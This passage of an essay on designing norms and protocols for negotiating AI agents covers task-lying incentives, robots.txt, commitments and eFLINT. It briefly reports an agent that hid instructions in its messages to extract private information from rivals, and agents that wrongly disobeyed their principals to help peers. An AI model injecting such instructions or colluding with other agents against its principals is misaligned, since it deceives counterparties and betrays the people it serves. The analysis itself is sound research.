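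Acting rightly towards a principal also takes more than obedience. The student's agent was right to refuse to arrange the secret invitation, although its principal had asked for it. An agent may also disobey wrongly to help its peers, as OpenAI's agents did. A rule requiring agents always to follow their principals would have prevented that disobedience, but it would also have made the student's agent arrange the invitation.

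Current agents are poorly equipped to make these judgements. Shapira and colleagues argue that they lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, who else their actions may affect, and what they owe to each. Without one, an agent tends to satisfy whoever makes the most urgent, recent or forceful request. Agents also can't reliably tell a legitimate instruction from text that looks like one, so better instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

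B's designer can leave B fewer judgements to make alone. The designer could have B delete a lock only when the store confirms that the process is dead, copy another firm's data only to do the requested job, and consult its own firm before changing anything that a third firm relies on. These limits would make B slower and sometimes less helpful. They would also help A and C predict what B will do, if their designers know about the limits and B keeps to them.

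## Norms agreed between designers

Besides announcing what their own agents will and won't do, the designers of A, B and C could agree on rules for all three. In their 1993 lecture *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to decide how their handheld assistants will arrange appointments with one another. One designer wants the assistants to agree quickly, even if the agreements are not the best possible. IBM's designer cares most that no assistant can manipulate another, and a third designer wants the highest average benefit. Despite these differences, they can agree on the rules of the negotiation.

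Rosenschein and Zlotkin call these rules a protocol. Besides the sequence of messages, their protocol specifies which deals the agents may make and what happens if they fail to agree. Each designer then writes a strategy, the agent's way of choosing among the permitted moves. In chess, the protocol would be the rules for moving the pieces, and the strategy would be a player's method of picking the next move. The protocol has to be public, but a designer can keep the strategy private.

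Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which work if designers build their agents to obey them. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted what they called "rules of encounter", which would make good conduct the choice that best serves each designer's interests.

### Judging a set of rules

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, list five qualities that the designers might want:

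- *Efficiency*: the agents don't leave gains unused. The deal should at least be Pareto-optimal, and a larger total gain is a secondary aim.
- *Stability*: no designer benefits from abandoning the recommended strategy while the others keep to it.
- *Simplicity*: negotiating takes little computation and few messages.
- *Distribution*: there is no central decision-maker to slow the system down or bring it to a halt by failing.
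- *Symmetry*: the rules ignore irrelevant differences between agents, such as who made them.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrate these qualities with a telephone that collects bids from three long-distance carriers whenever someone makes a call. The carriers could profitably carry the call for as little as 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the system is distributed and symmetric but lacks the other three qualities. The cheapest carrier has reason to study its rivals and bid more than 18 cents. If it guesses wrong and bids 21, the call goes to a carrier with higher costs.

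Paying the winner the second-lowest bid, as in the auction that Kraus describes, gives the system all five qualities, but the caller pays 20 cents instead of 18. The five qualities don't include the caller's interests, and no callers attended the designers' meeting.

The criteria can also conflict. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* compares two ways of handling agents that may misstate how much their goals are worth to them. The stricter mechanism is more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

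### Two agents with letters to deliver

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, introduced a problem in which two agents start at a post office, deliver their letters and return. The agents can exchange letters before they leave, and their effort is measured only by the distance they travel.

In an example from the 1996 paper, both agents have letters for the same two addresses. One address is 1 km from the post office, and the other is 2 km from it in a different direction. An agent working alone makes a 2 km round trip to the near address and a 4 km round trip to the far one, 6 km in total. Its gain from a deal is the distance it saves.

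| Deal | Agent 1 travels | Agent 2 travels | Gains | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 km | 6 km | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 near, agent 2 far | 2 km | 4 km | 4 and 2 | 8 |
| Agent 1 far, agent 2 near | 4 km | 2 km | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| Agent 1 delivers everything | 6 km | 0 km | 0 and 6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 delivers everything | 0 km | 6 km | 6 and 0 | 0 |

Every agreement saves 6 km in total, so the agents can't use the total to choose between them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein choose the deal with the largest product of gains, which favours balanced deals. The rule comes from John Nash, who proved that it is the only one to meet five conditions: nobody does worse than without a deal, no other deal would help one agent without hurting another, agents in equal positions gain equally, the units of measurement don't matter, and removing options that the agents would not have chosen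 leaves the result unchanged. Two deals tie here, so the agents toss a coin for the near address, and each saves 3 km on average.

They can reach this result by bargaining. In each round, both make an offer at the same time, and neither may ask for more than it did before. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends and each delivers its own letters. To decide whether to concede, an agent calculates

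risk = (gain from its own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from its own offer.

The agent with the lower risk has more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes. If the risks are equal, both do.

In the first round, each agent proposes that the other deliver everything. Each agent's risk is 1, so both concede. In the second round, each offers to go to the near address, and each agent's risk is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. Both should therefore concede again and toss the coin. But if an agent expects the other to concede and refuses to do so itself, it can get the near address for certain and gain 4 instead of an expected 3. If both refuse, they have no deal.

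The strategy is therefore efficient but not stable. In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein made it stable by having the agents choose at random in the last round. With these numbers, each would concede two times out of three. Neither could then gain by changing its strategy, but one negotiation in nine would break down, and the average gain would fall from 3 km to 2.67 km.

Allowing agents to offer weighted lotteries avoids this loss. For example, they might agree to a lottery in which one agent has a 40% chance of having to deliver everything and the other has a 60% chance. Zlotkin and Rosenschein showed that the original strategy is stable when agents can make such offers. The strategy also divides the expected gains equally, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

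### Hiding a letter or inventing one

So far, each agent knows which letters the others are carrying. If the sacks are closed, each agent has to declare its letters, and it may benefit from lying.

Suppose lotteries are not allowed, except for a coin toss to break a tie, and agent 1 hides its letter for the near address. Agent 1 then appears to have only a 4 km trip to the far address, so it would gain nothing by agreeing to go there. Under the deal with the largest product of apparent gains, agent 1 takes agent 2's letter to the near address. It delivers its hidden letter on the same trip, travels 2 km and has a real gain of 4.

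Agent 1 could instead declare both real letters and invent a third, for a house 3 km beyond the near address. Delivering all three alone would take 12 km. Agent 2 won't accept the invented letter, since delivering it would take 8 km and agent 2's own work takes only 6. The rule therefore gives agent 1 everything on the near side. Agent 1 then turns back at the near address and again gains 4.

Either lie reduces agent 2's expected gain by 1 km and leaves the total gain unchanged. If both agents hide their near letters, the total gain also falls. One of them makes the far trip for both, but each has to deliver its own hidden letter, so together they travel 8 km instead of 6. Each then gains only 2 km on average, but neither would do better by telling the truth while the other lied.

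An all-or-nothing lottery removes the temptation in this example. A weighted coin toss determines which agent delivers all the declared letters.

| What agent 1 declares | Real gain if the agents divide the letters | Real gain with an all-or-nothing lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 3 on average | 3 |
| No letter for the near address | 4 | 2.67 |
| An extra letter beyond the near address | 4 | 1.5 |

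When agent 1 hides a letter, it appears to have less work, so its chance of having to deliver everything falls from a half to a third. But if it wins the toss, it still has to travel 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. When it invents a letter, it appears to have more to gain from a deal, and its chance of having to deliver everything rises to three quarters. There is also a one in four chance that agent 2 has to deliver everything, in which case it will ask for the invented letter and expose the lie.

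The lottery makes the deliveries slower because one agent has to travel 6 km to deliver everything. If the agents divide the letters, both are back once the second agent has travelled 4 km.

### Where telling the truth is safe

In some settings, the lottery fails to prevent some lies. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's main results concern *task-oriented domains*, in which agents can redistribute their tasks and never interfere with each other. They classify these domains by how the cost *c* of a set of tasks changes as the set grows.

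A domain is *subadditive* if the cost *c* of doing two sets of tasks together is never more than the sum of their separate costs: *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*). Letter delivery is subadditive if the agents must return to the post office. If they don't have to return, two addresses 1 km from the post office in opposite directions require 1 km of travel each when visited separately but 3 km when visited together, so the domain is not subadditive.

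A domain is *concave* if adding a set of tasks to a workload never increases the cost by more than adding the same set to only part of that workload. Database queries are an example, because the more results an agent already has, the more likely it is that it can reuse them.

A domain is *modular* if combining two sets of tasks saves exactly the cost of the tasks they share: *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*). Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example is sending faxes when the only cost is connecting to each machine. Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive.

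They also divide invented tasks into *phantoms*, which the agent can't produce if asked, and *decoys*, which it can create on demand, such as a letter scribbled at the last moment. The table lists the lies that can benefit an agent in at least some encounters.

| Domain | Dividing the tasks | Any weighted lottery | All-or-nothing lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subadditive | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding, decoys; phantoms if the penalty is too low | Decoys; phantoms if the penalty is too low |
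| Concave | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding | None |
| Modular | Hiding | Hiding | None |

In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that no undetectable lie would benefit an agent once agents could use lotteries. Their 1996 paper gives a counterexample. Even in a modular domain, an agent that hides a letter can sometimes raise its expected gain slightly above the 4 it would get by being honest, unless the lottery has to be all-or-nothing.

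A decoy can benefit the liar even with an all-or-nothing lottery if the roads form loops. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, two agents gain 1.5 each if both are honest. Suppose one falsely claims to have a letter for an address that it would pass anyway, but that would require a detour for anyone delivering everything. The liar's gain rises to 1.72, while the other agent's falls to 0.5, partly because the other agent may have to deliver a worthless letter. The liar needs to know only that its own deliveries require more travel than the other agent's. Decoys should be especially easy for software agents to make, since a program can generate a plausible extra job almost instantly.

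Suppose A and B both need a list of last month's deliveries before running their own queries in the data store. One agent could produce the list for both. This domain is concave, so if they use an all-or-nothing lottery, neither can reduce its work by lying. But the theorem counts only the work of running the queries. An honest agent has to tell another firm everything its own firm wants to know, and the winner of the lottery also hands over its queries for the other agent to run. A firm with sensitive plans may prefer to forgo the savings.

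The theory of task-oriented domains does not cover C's lock, because C's action affects what A and B can do. Rosenschein and Zlotkin call settings with such side effects *state-oriented domains* and acknowledge that lying is harder to prevent there.

### When the assumptions fail

The designers at the meeting have to know what their agents will negotiate about so they can tell which row of the table applies. A single loop in the road can make a safe rule unsafe. Knowing the subject in advance was a reasonable requirement for assistants built only to schedule meetings, but an agent based on a language model may negotiate a delivery slot and a lease on the same day, so its designers may not be able to meet it.

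The designers also have to know what moves the agents can make. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents pushed its opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proofs cover false statements about tasks, but not messages that take control of the other agent's reasoning. A protocol that accepted only a list of tasks in a fixed format would make this attack much harder.

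Their theory also treats each negotiation as isolated, so an agent can't make promises about future negotiations or expect its conduct today to affect them. The reciprocal agents that Sen studied can. If the two letter carriers kept accounts, agent 1 might agree to deliver everything today in return for a free morning tomorrow. Memory can also discourage lies, since agent 2 may notice that agent 1 has a letter beyond the near address every day. But it can also reward stubbornness, because an agent known for standing firm in the last round could get the near address every time.

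Repeated meetings make one of the theory's assumptions more realistic. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that a designer prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. A firm might reasonably take the $50 if it expects to choose only once. Over hundreds of small negotiations, wins and losses largely even out, so such gambles become easier to accept.

The rules also assume that agents keep their commitments. In the example with the decoy, suppose that both agents are honest and the one with less work loses the toss. It has to travel 7 km to deliver everything, although delivering its own letters would have taken only 4 km. The agreement was worth making, but the agent now has a reason to abandon it. The rules therefore need enforcement even if telling the truth is in every agent's interest.

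The last assumption, that all designers take part, can be relaxed if the recommended strategy is stable. A designer who missed the meeting but uses the protocol will then also do best by adopting that strategy. Agents that ignore the protocol altogether are still a threat.

In practice, companies seem closer to writing separate codes than to agreeing on a common one. Clubic, citing two Financial Times sources, reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiation norms for its own agents. The company consulted law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side. It wants to know when an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation, and how much it should distrust the other agent. Anthropic declined to comment. Such norms may be sensible, but a rival company's agent has no obligation to follow them.

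Trials at Anthropic suggest that without rules that make one strategy best for everyone, agents using a larger model get better results. In Project Deal, agents using Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than those using the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a later trial, 201 employees exchanged books through their agents, and the results were scored based on how Claude ranked the books for each person. Telling an agent to be ruthless raised its score by 0.02, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

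The rules were symmetric in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's sense, since they were the same for both models, but the stronger model still had an advantage. Part of that advantage probably comes from open-ended haggling, where it helps to be good at reading and persuading the other side. If the agents only had to declare their tasks truthfully and let the protocol calculate a deal, a stronger model would have less to exploit.

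### An agreement about visiting software

The robots exclusion standard has been an agreement between designers on the web since 1994. Martijn Koster proposed it after early crawlers, the programs that visit web pages automatically, had overloaded some servers. A website's owner places a file called robots.txt at the site's root address. The file lists parts of the site that crawlers should not visit, and it can give different instructions to different crawlers by name. A crawler should read the file before it visits other pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, issued a formal version of the standard in 2022.

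The standard is simple, since a site's owner can write the file in a minute, and distributed, since no central authority has to approve it. But the file doesn't block anything, and the formal version of the standard specifies that its rules do not control access. Crawlers also choose the names they give, so a program can avoid rules addressed to it by using another name.

Stability was less of a problem at first because the file often helped crawlers too, by steering them away from pages with no value to a search engine, including automatically generated pages that could continue forever. The rules stayed the same, but the reason to comply changed as crawlers' goals changed. A company that collects text to train or inform an AI system may want the pages that an owner has closed, and so gain by ignoring the file.

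In a 2025 paper, *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues varied the instructions in robots.txt files at their own institution and measured the compliance of 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The results come from one institution's websites, and they may overstate compliance in general, since operators who intend to break the rules have good reason not to identify their bots.

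Another problem is that the standard was written for programs that crawl the web on their own schedule, whereas an agent may open a page because its user has just asked a question about it. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person requested the visit. This is reasonable for a single page that the user could have opened in a browser, but less convincing when one request leads an agent to open 200 pages, which places much the same load on the server as a crawler would.

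### What agent-to-agent protocols settle

The Agent2Agent standard (A2A) covers the mechanics of working together. An agent publishes its skills, its network address and the credentials it requires. An agent that receives a task can reject it, ask for more information, or report that it is working, has finished or has failed.

With A2A, A could find B, ask it to clean the table and learn when the work was done. The standard doesn't specify whether B should accept, how to set a price, or which job to do first. It also doesn't guarantee that B has described its skills honestly or determine what B owes A if the table arrives late. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied how agents should reach agreements and set aside how they exchange messages, while A2A does roughly the reverse. A2A could carry the declarations and offers that a negotiation protocol defines.

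Even a complete negotiation protocol would not settle the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* that outcomes between agents depend on how well each agent represents its principal. Designers often reduce users' interests to proxies such as completed tasks or sales. An agent could then follow every rule of a protocol and still accept a deal that suits the seller better than its user. The user may struggle to find out why, because the agents' dealings are fast and difficult to audit.

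According to Clubic, Anthropic has studied the idea of a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. This resembles a mandate in French law, which prevents a representative from acting outside the powers they were given. Such a document could help B determine whether A has authority to promise payment, but not whether the payment was fair.

More rules are not always better. Harvard Business Review published the results of a 2026 simulation in which agents represented companies looking for business partners. The researchers varied how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed, how much decision-making authority the agents had, whether agents could see one another's reputations, and how tightly a protocol structured their interaction.

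Disclosure was the only measure that helped consistently. Greater authority helped mainly when agents had to move from evaluating an exchange to committing to it. Visible reputations made agents more likely to engage with a potential partner, propose an exploratory meeting and consider an opportunity viable. The structured protocol reduced progress in the early and middle stages.

This finding is weaker evidence against protocols than it may appear. The Spanish version of the article, published by Infobae, does not specify the protocol's rules, the models, the number of runs or the size of any effect. A badly chosen protocol could explain the result. The simulation also measured whether exchanges moved forward, and a protocol that stopped unsuitable exchanges early would score badly on that measure while saving both companies time. The article also reports a survey of 55 executives who work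 on finding business customers, 45% of whom thought their company was ready for agents to generate or accept leads, but this does not support the simulation's results.

Disclosure plausibly helps, since an agent can't recognise a good match without knowing what the other company offers. But the researchers controlled how much the companies disclosed. On an open network, each company would decide for itself, and might reveal less than the group needs or give false information. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's work addresses that problem, so their protocols may complement the simulation's result. A few rules that make honest disclosure safe could help more than a detailed script for the whole conversation.

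### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents can also develop conventions without a meeting of designers. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in Science Advances in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied populations of 24 to 200 agents built on language models. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a shared list. Both agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise. The researchers gave each agent a record of only its own recent rounds and didn't tell it that it belonged to a larger population.

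The populations nevertheless settled on a single name. They also favoured some names over others even when individual agents initially had no preference, so testing one agent alone would not have predicted the group's choice.

The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners chose. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to that name. The number of agents needed depended on the model and on which name was already established.

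This experiment is a coordination game, like drivers choosing a side of the road. A, B and C might settle on a date format this way. The letter carriers have a harder problem, because both want the near address. They too could develop a convention, but the more stubborn agent might always get its way. Another limitation of the experiment is that each population consisted of copies of the same model, which may agree more easily than agents from different designers.

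The effect of committed minorities matters on a network where one company supplies many of the agents. If all of its agents insist on the same date format, the others may adopt it even if another format would suit most of them better. This could happen without the company persuading anyone or even intending it. If designers chose the format at a meeting, those from outside the company could at least object.

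## Writing norms that agents can represent

Suppose the designers of A, B and C meet and agree on the sentence "Do not hold shared files longer than you need." They all have C's overnight lock in mind, but they could still build agents that interpret the sentence differently. One agent might release a file after every write, while another treats a whole night's work as a single need. If the designers want their agents to act on the sentence and recognise a breach of it, they have to write it in a more exact form. Each time they make it more exact, it loses something that the plain sentence had.

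### From a sentence to a rule

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one. Logicians call these deontic notions. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose norms of all three kinds for teams of programmers and agents. For example, an agent must scan code for security flaws before checking it in, must not check in code that leaks private data, and may create new branches of the code if it leads the team.

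Designers can often restate a prohibition as an obligation, which may be easier to check. For example, a rule that C must not hold a file after noon becomes a rule that C must release the file by noon. A permission can settle whether an agent may act, such as whether B may delete a dead lock.

In 1995, the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar that divides a rule into five parts: who it applies to, whether they must or may do something, what that action is, when the rule applies, and the penalty for breaking it. The table shows the designers' sentence and a stricter version divided this way.

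| Part | Plain sentence | Stricter version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Not stated | Any agent with a lock on a shared file |
| Must, must not or may | Must not | Must not |
| What | Hold the file | Keep the lock |
| When | Longer than it needs | More than ten minutes after another agent asks for the file |
| Or else | Not stated | It gets no new locks for an hour |

In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, only the stricter version is a rule, because a rule has an "or else" and a norm does not. ("Norm" covers both here.)

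An agent can now work out when it is in breach and what the consequences will be. But the rule no longer includes the word "need", so it has lost the purpose of the original sentence. Like a ten-minute expiry limit, it makes no allowance for a long write. An agent that finished long ago can keep the file for another ten minutes after someone asks for it. C could even release the lock on time and take it back a second later.

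### What counts as holding a file

The store's log has entries for processes that create a lock, write to a file, remove a lock or die, but none for "holding". The designers therefore need counts-as rules, which connect such events to the terms of a norm. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as bidding the next price for the object on display.

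For the store, creating a lock on a shared file can count as starting to hold it. A lock whose process has died is harder to classify. If C still counts as holding the file, its crash puts it in breach. If it doesn't, the lock belongs to nobody, and C's firm is not responsible for the delay. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the log determines which is right. As van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge, people can dispute how to classify an event, even in court. Someone has to choose the classification, and a program can then apply it consistently.

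An action can also count as using a power, which is the ability to change what others must or may do. When the auctioneer closes the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay. Under the stricter rule, A has a power over C, because when A asks for a file, C must release it within ten minutes. A could abuse this power by asking for every file that C opens.

Power and permission are also separate from physical ability. B may be able to delete C's lock through the store's software even though no rule permits it, and the deletion would free the file.

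### A commitment from C to A

The rule in the table doesn't identify anyone to whom C owes the release. A commitment does. In the notation of *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019), a commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor undertakes to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. With the first letter spelled out to avoid confusion with agent C, the example becomes:

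Commitment(agent C, agent A, A asks for the deliveries file, C releases its lock within ten minutes).

A commitment also has a life cycle. *Tosca* (2017) describes Cupid, a language that infers the state of each commitment from the messages agents have exchanged. In Cupid's style, with times in minutes, C's commitment might look like this:

```
commitment Release C to A
create offer
detach ask[,offer + 480]
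discharge free[,ask + 10]
```

| What happens | State of the commitment |
| --- | --- |
| C offers to free the file on request | Created |
| Eight hours pass and A hasn't asked | Expired |
| A asks in time | Detached, so C now owes the release |
| C frees the file within ten minutes of the request | Discharged |
| Ten minutes pass without a release | Violated |

Anyone who sees the messages can work out these states. Some earlier agent languages defined a message by what its sender intended. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that an observer would have to know the sender's internal workings to check the intention. A can see that C made an offer and that the lock is still there, but it can't inspect C's intentions.

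A program that tracks commitments must match each release to the right request. Otherwise, C could discharge its commitment by releasing some other file. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a commitment begins with an order for figs and ends with a payment for jam.

Second, a simple condition doesn't specify the order of events. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) notes that a debtor can bring about the consequent before the antecedent holds. If C released the file at noon, took it back at one and received A's request at two, C could claim to have already released it. Writing the order and the deadline into the commitment prevents this and makes clear that C is liable if the timing is wrong.

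The creditor can also release the debtor from a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from Munindar Singh's 1999 theory of commitments, which also gives the power of release to the context, meaning whatever body sets the policies governing the commitment. If C owes A a file, A can release C by saying it no longer needs the file, but B can't release C.

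C's commitment specifies who can complain more exactly than the designers' sentence did, but it protects only A, while the sentence protected everyone who uses the store. If every agent made such a commitment to every other, three agents would need 6 commitments and a hundred would need 9,900. If the store's operator were the only creditor, a hundred agents would need just 100, but A would depend on the operator to act on its complaint.

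### Whether anyone can oblige C

Mark Burgess challenges the idea of obliging C at all in promise theory, which he began developing in 2004 for software that maintains computers. In this theory, an agent can promise only its own behaviour, so the designers of A and B can't determine what C will do by writing a rule for it. Burgess calls trying to do so an imposition, and compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The other person may not notice the ball or have any reason to catch it.

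Cooperation instead requires an offer and an acceptance. C promises to release files on request, and A promises to rely on this. If C's offer covers every file but A accepts it only for the deliveries table, the offer takes effect only for that table. A contract is a set of such promises in both directions.

In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) argue that a lawgiver who wants compliance would do better to obtain a promise than to issue an obligation, because the lawgiver can't tell whether an agent has accepted the obligation. They also consider promises simpler, because a promise is an event at a particular time, while an obligation may have no clear source and may contradict other obligations.

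The two notions give different results for C's lock.

| Question | Obligation | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What if C never agreed? | The rule applies to C anyway | C has broken no promise |
| What can A expect? | What C ought to do | What C has announced it will do |
| Who decides whether C complied? | Whoever applies the common rule | Each agent for itself |
| What follows a failure? | Whatever the rule attaches to a breach | Others trust C less |
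| Who can end it? | Whoever has authority over the rule | C, by making a promise incompatible with it |

The last row matters to A because A has little to rely on if C can withdraw its promise a minute before the deadline, although A will trust C less next time. Singh's theory also lets a debtor cancel a commitment, but only the creditor or the context can release the debtor from it.

Promise theory is right that writing down a rule doesn't make an agent follow it. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) describes promises as neither guarantees nor obligations. Rules and promises therefore both leave A uncertain about what C will do.

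Some of the arguments against obligations are weaker. Bergstra and Burgess write that it makes little sense to reduce a machine's promises to obligations because computers can't feel ethical responsibility, but a program can record a duty and detect a breach without feeling anything. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) objects that obliging an agent may impair its autonomy, but concedes that this depends on a questionable conception of obligation. If agents were bound only by their promises, a newcomer that promised nothing could hold a file all week without giving A and B grounds for complaint, which is what the designers met to prevent.

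The most useful lesson for the store is to get each promise from a party that can keep it. A crashed process can't keep a promise to remove its lock, but the store's operator can promise that no lock will outlast its time limit, because the operator controls the software that can delete old locks. The agents would then promise to save their work before the limit.

### Agreeing by message

Before C can owe A anything, the two agents have to exchange an offer or a request and an answer. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, present a tool for programming agents to follow a protocol for such messages. A short protocol for handing over a file could look like this:

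```
Handover {
  roles Waiter, Holder
  parameters out ID key, out file, out minutes, out answer

  Waiter -> Holder: Ask[out ID key, out file, out minutes]
  Holder -> Waiter: Agree[in ID key, in file, in minutes, out answer]
  Holder -> Waiter: Refuse[in ID key, in file, out answer]
}
```

The sender must already know any item marked "in", and must supply any item marked "out" for the first time. C can't send "Agree" before it receives "Ask", because it doesn't yet know the file or the deadline. "Agree" and "Refuse" both supply the answer, so C can send only one of them for each request. The protocol needs no separate list of steps, and it works even if the network loses messages or delivers them out of order, since agents can safely resend them.

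The programmer then writes the agent's private reasoning in Python:

```
@adapter.decision
def reply(enabled):
    for m in enabled.messages(Agree):
        if m["minutes"] >= 10:
            m.bind(answer="yes")
        else:
            no = next(enabled.messages(Refuse, ID=m["ID"]))
            no.bind(answer="no")
```

Kiko's adapter, the component between the agent and the network, supplies partly completed messages that the agent could send at that point. The agent completes the ones it chooses, and the adapter checks them together against the agent's history. If a programming error makes C both agree and refuse, the adapter sends neither message. Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way comply with the protocol.

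Their guarantee covers only messages that pass through the adapter. Kiko can prevent C from giving A two contradictory answers, but C can still agree to release the file and then keep it.

### A check that runs on a log

eFLINT, the language that van Binsbergen and colleagues designed, can represent the duty that follows a request. This fragment is a simplified version for the store:

```
Fact agent
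Fact file
Fact lock Identified by agent * file
Fact late Identified by agent * file

Duty release-duty Holder agent1 Claimant agent2
  Related to file
  Violated when late(agent1, file)

Act ask-for Actor agent2 Related to agent1, file
  Holds when lock(agent1, file)
  Creates release-duty(agent1, agent2, file)
```

The first four lines declare what the program can track. The duty has a holder, who must act, and a claimant, who can demand the action. The last part gives a waiting agent the power to create the duty by asking for a locked file. A full version would also end the duty when the holder releases the file.

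Suppose C locks the file at 02:10 and crashes at 02:15. A's request for the file at 08:00 creates C's duty. eFLINT has no built-in clock, so another program has to count ten minutes and report at 08:10 that C is late. The check then finds a violation by C, with A as the claimant, and anyone who runs it with the same rules and log gets the same result.

The check can't show whether C crashed, forgot the lock or kept it out of spite, unless someone adds those facts and a rule that uses them. It also covers only what is in the log. eFLINT normally treats an unrecorded fact as false, so if A's request is missing from the log, C has no duty. Designers can instead declare a fact "open", and then the program stops and prompts for the missing information.

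The Products and Data Exchange, a Dutch platform released in October 2025, uses a version of eFLINT to check data transactions against privacy law and the platform's own rules. The rules took up 1,543 lines in April 2026. In tests by van Binsbergen and colleagues, this version took 3.7 seconds to check the most complex of four sample scenarios, which had 49 statements, while the original version took 19.5 seconds. A few seconds are acceptable before a firm hands over a dataset, but would be too long before every lock in a busy store. However, a rule about locks would be much shorter, and a check that runs after the event doesn't delay anyone.

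### After a breach

The designers may also want a norm for agents that have broken the first one. If C keeps the file past the deadline, it should at least tell A when the file will be free.

This is hard to express in a simple logic of obligation. Suppose that "C ought to do something" means that C does it whenever everything goes as it should. In that case C releases the file on time and has no delay to report, so under this logic C has no duty to report a delay, even when the file is late and A needs the report.

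Event-based languages avoid the problem by treating a violation as another fact that rules can use. In Cupid, the violation of one commitment can create another. In a vision paper, Dam and colleagues propose the same approach for software teams but don't test it. If a testing agent fails to deliver its results, the breach could automatically create a new commitment that reassigns the work or refers it to a human reviewer.

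Designers still need to be careful about how they create a duty. In eFLINT, a designer could derive C's duty to report from the violation of its duty to release the file. But eFLINT recalculates derived facts after each event, so when C finally releases the file, both duties end, even if C never reported anything. To make the duty to report last, the designer has to have an event create it. The plain instruction "if you are late, say so" didn't raise this question, because most people would assume that C still owes A an explanation after releasing the file.

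### Two norms that conflict

Suppose the store also forbids agents from leaving a table half-written. C starts a fifteen-minute write, and A asks for the file two minutes later. When the deadline arrives, C still has three minutes of writing left. It will break a norm whether it keeps the lock past the deadline or releases the lock with the table half-written.

An eFLINT program with both norms reports a violation in either case. If C releases the file, the release takes effect despite being forbidden, and the program records the breach. The program cannot rank one norm above the other. Lawyers often resolve such conflicts by preferring the higher authority or the more specific rule, and van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that a language needs explicit priorities to do the same. At present, the designers have to find the conflict themselves and write an exception, such as extra time to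 finish a write that began before the request.

Adding an exception is harder when several firms contribute to one set of rules. In eFLINT, an action must meet every precondition anyone has attached to it, and a duty is violated if any one of its violation conditions holds. If A's firm and B's firm each add conditions of either kind, the combined rules can only become stricter for C. Making an exception therefore means changing an existing condition, which requires the agreement of whoever wrote it.

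Norms can also fail to determine a result. Suppose a rule gives a waiting agent the file next if no other agent is getting it next, and A and B are both waiting. Giving the file to either one satisfies the rule. eFLINT's original interpreter returned one of these answers, and users couldn't predict which. A newer version returns both, so designers can see that they still need a tie-breaker, such as who asked first.

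### What "overload" means

Another norm might forbid agents from repeating their requests while the store is "overloaded". People can use this word without agreeing on exactly when a store becomes overloaded, but a program needs a test that determines whether it is.

In eFLINT, a designer can leave such a term open in the general norm and define it later for a particular setting. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe an experiment that did this with European privacy law, which uses phrases such as "undue delay" without fixing their meaning. A medical consortium's agreement made some of the law's provisions specific enough for a computer to apply. The formal version of the law didn't have to change, so other groups could reuse it with different definitions.

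The three firms could similarly share one norm about overload and let each store define the term. One store might define overload as using more than 90% of its capacity for a minute. This definition is easy to check, but an agent that understands it can push the store to 89% of capacity, which the vague norm might have discouraged.

If each agent judges for itself whether the store is overloaded, a greedy agent has an incentive to say no. The store's operator can instead measure the load and give every agent the same reading. Writing the norm in a formal language shows that "overloaded" needs a definition, but it can't determine whether 90% is the right figure.

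### Giving a language model the norm in words

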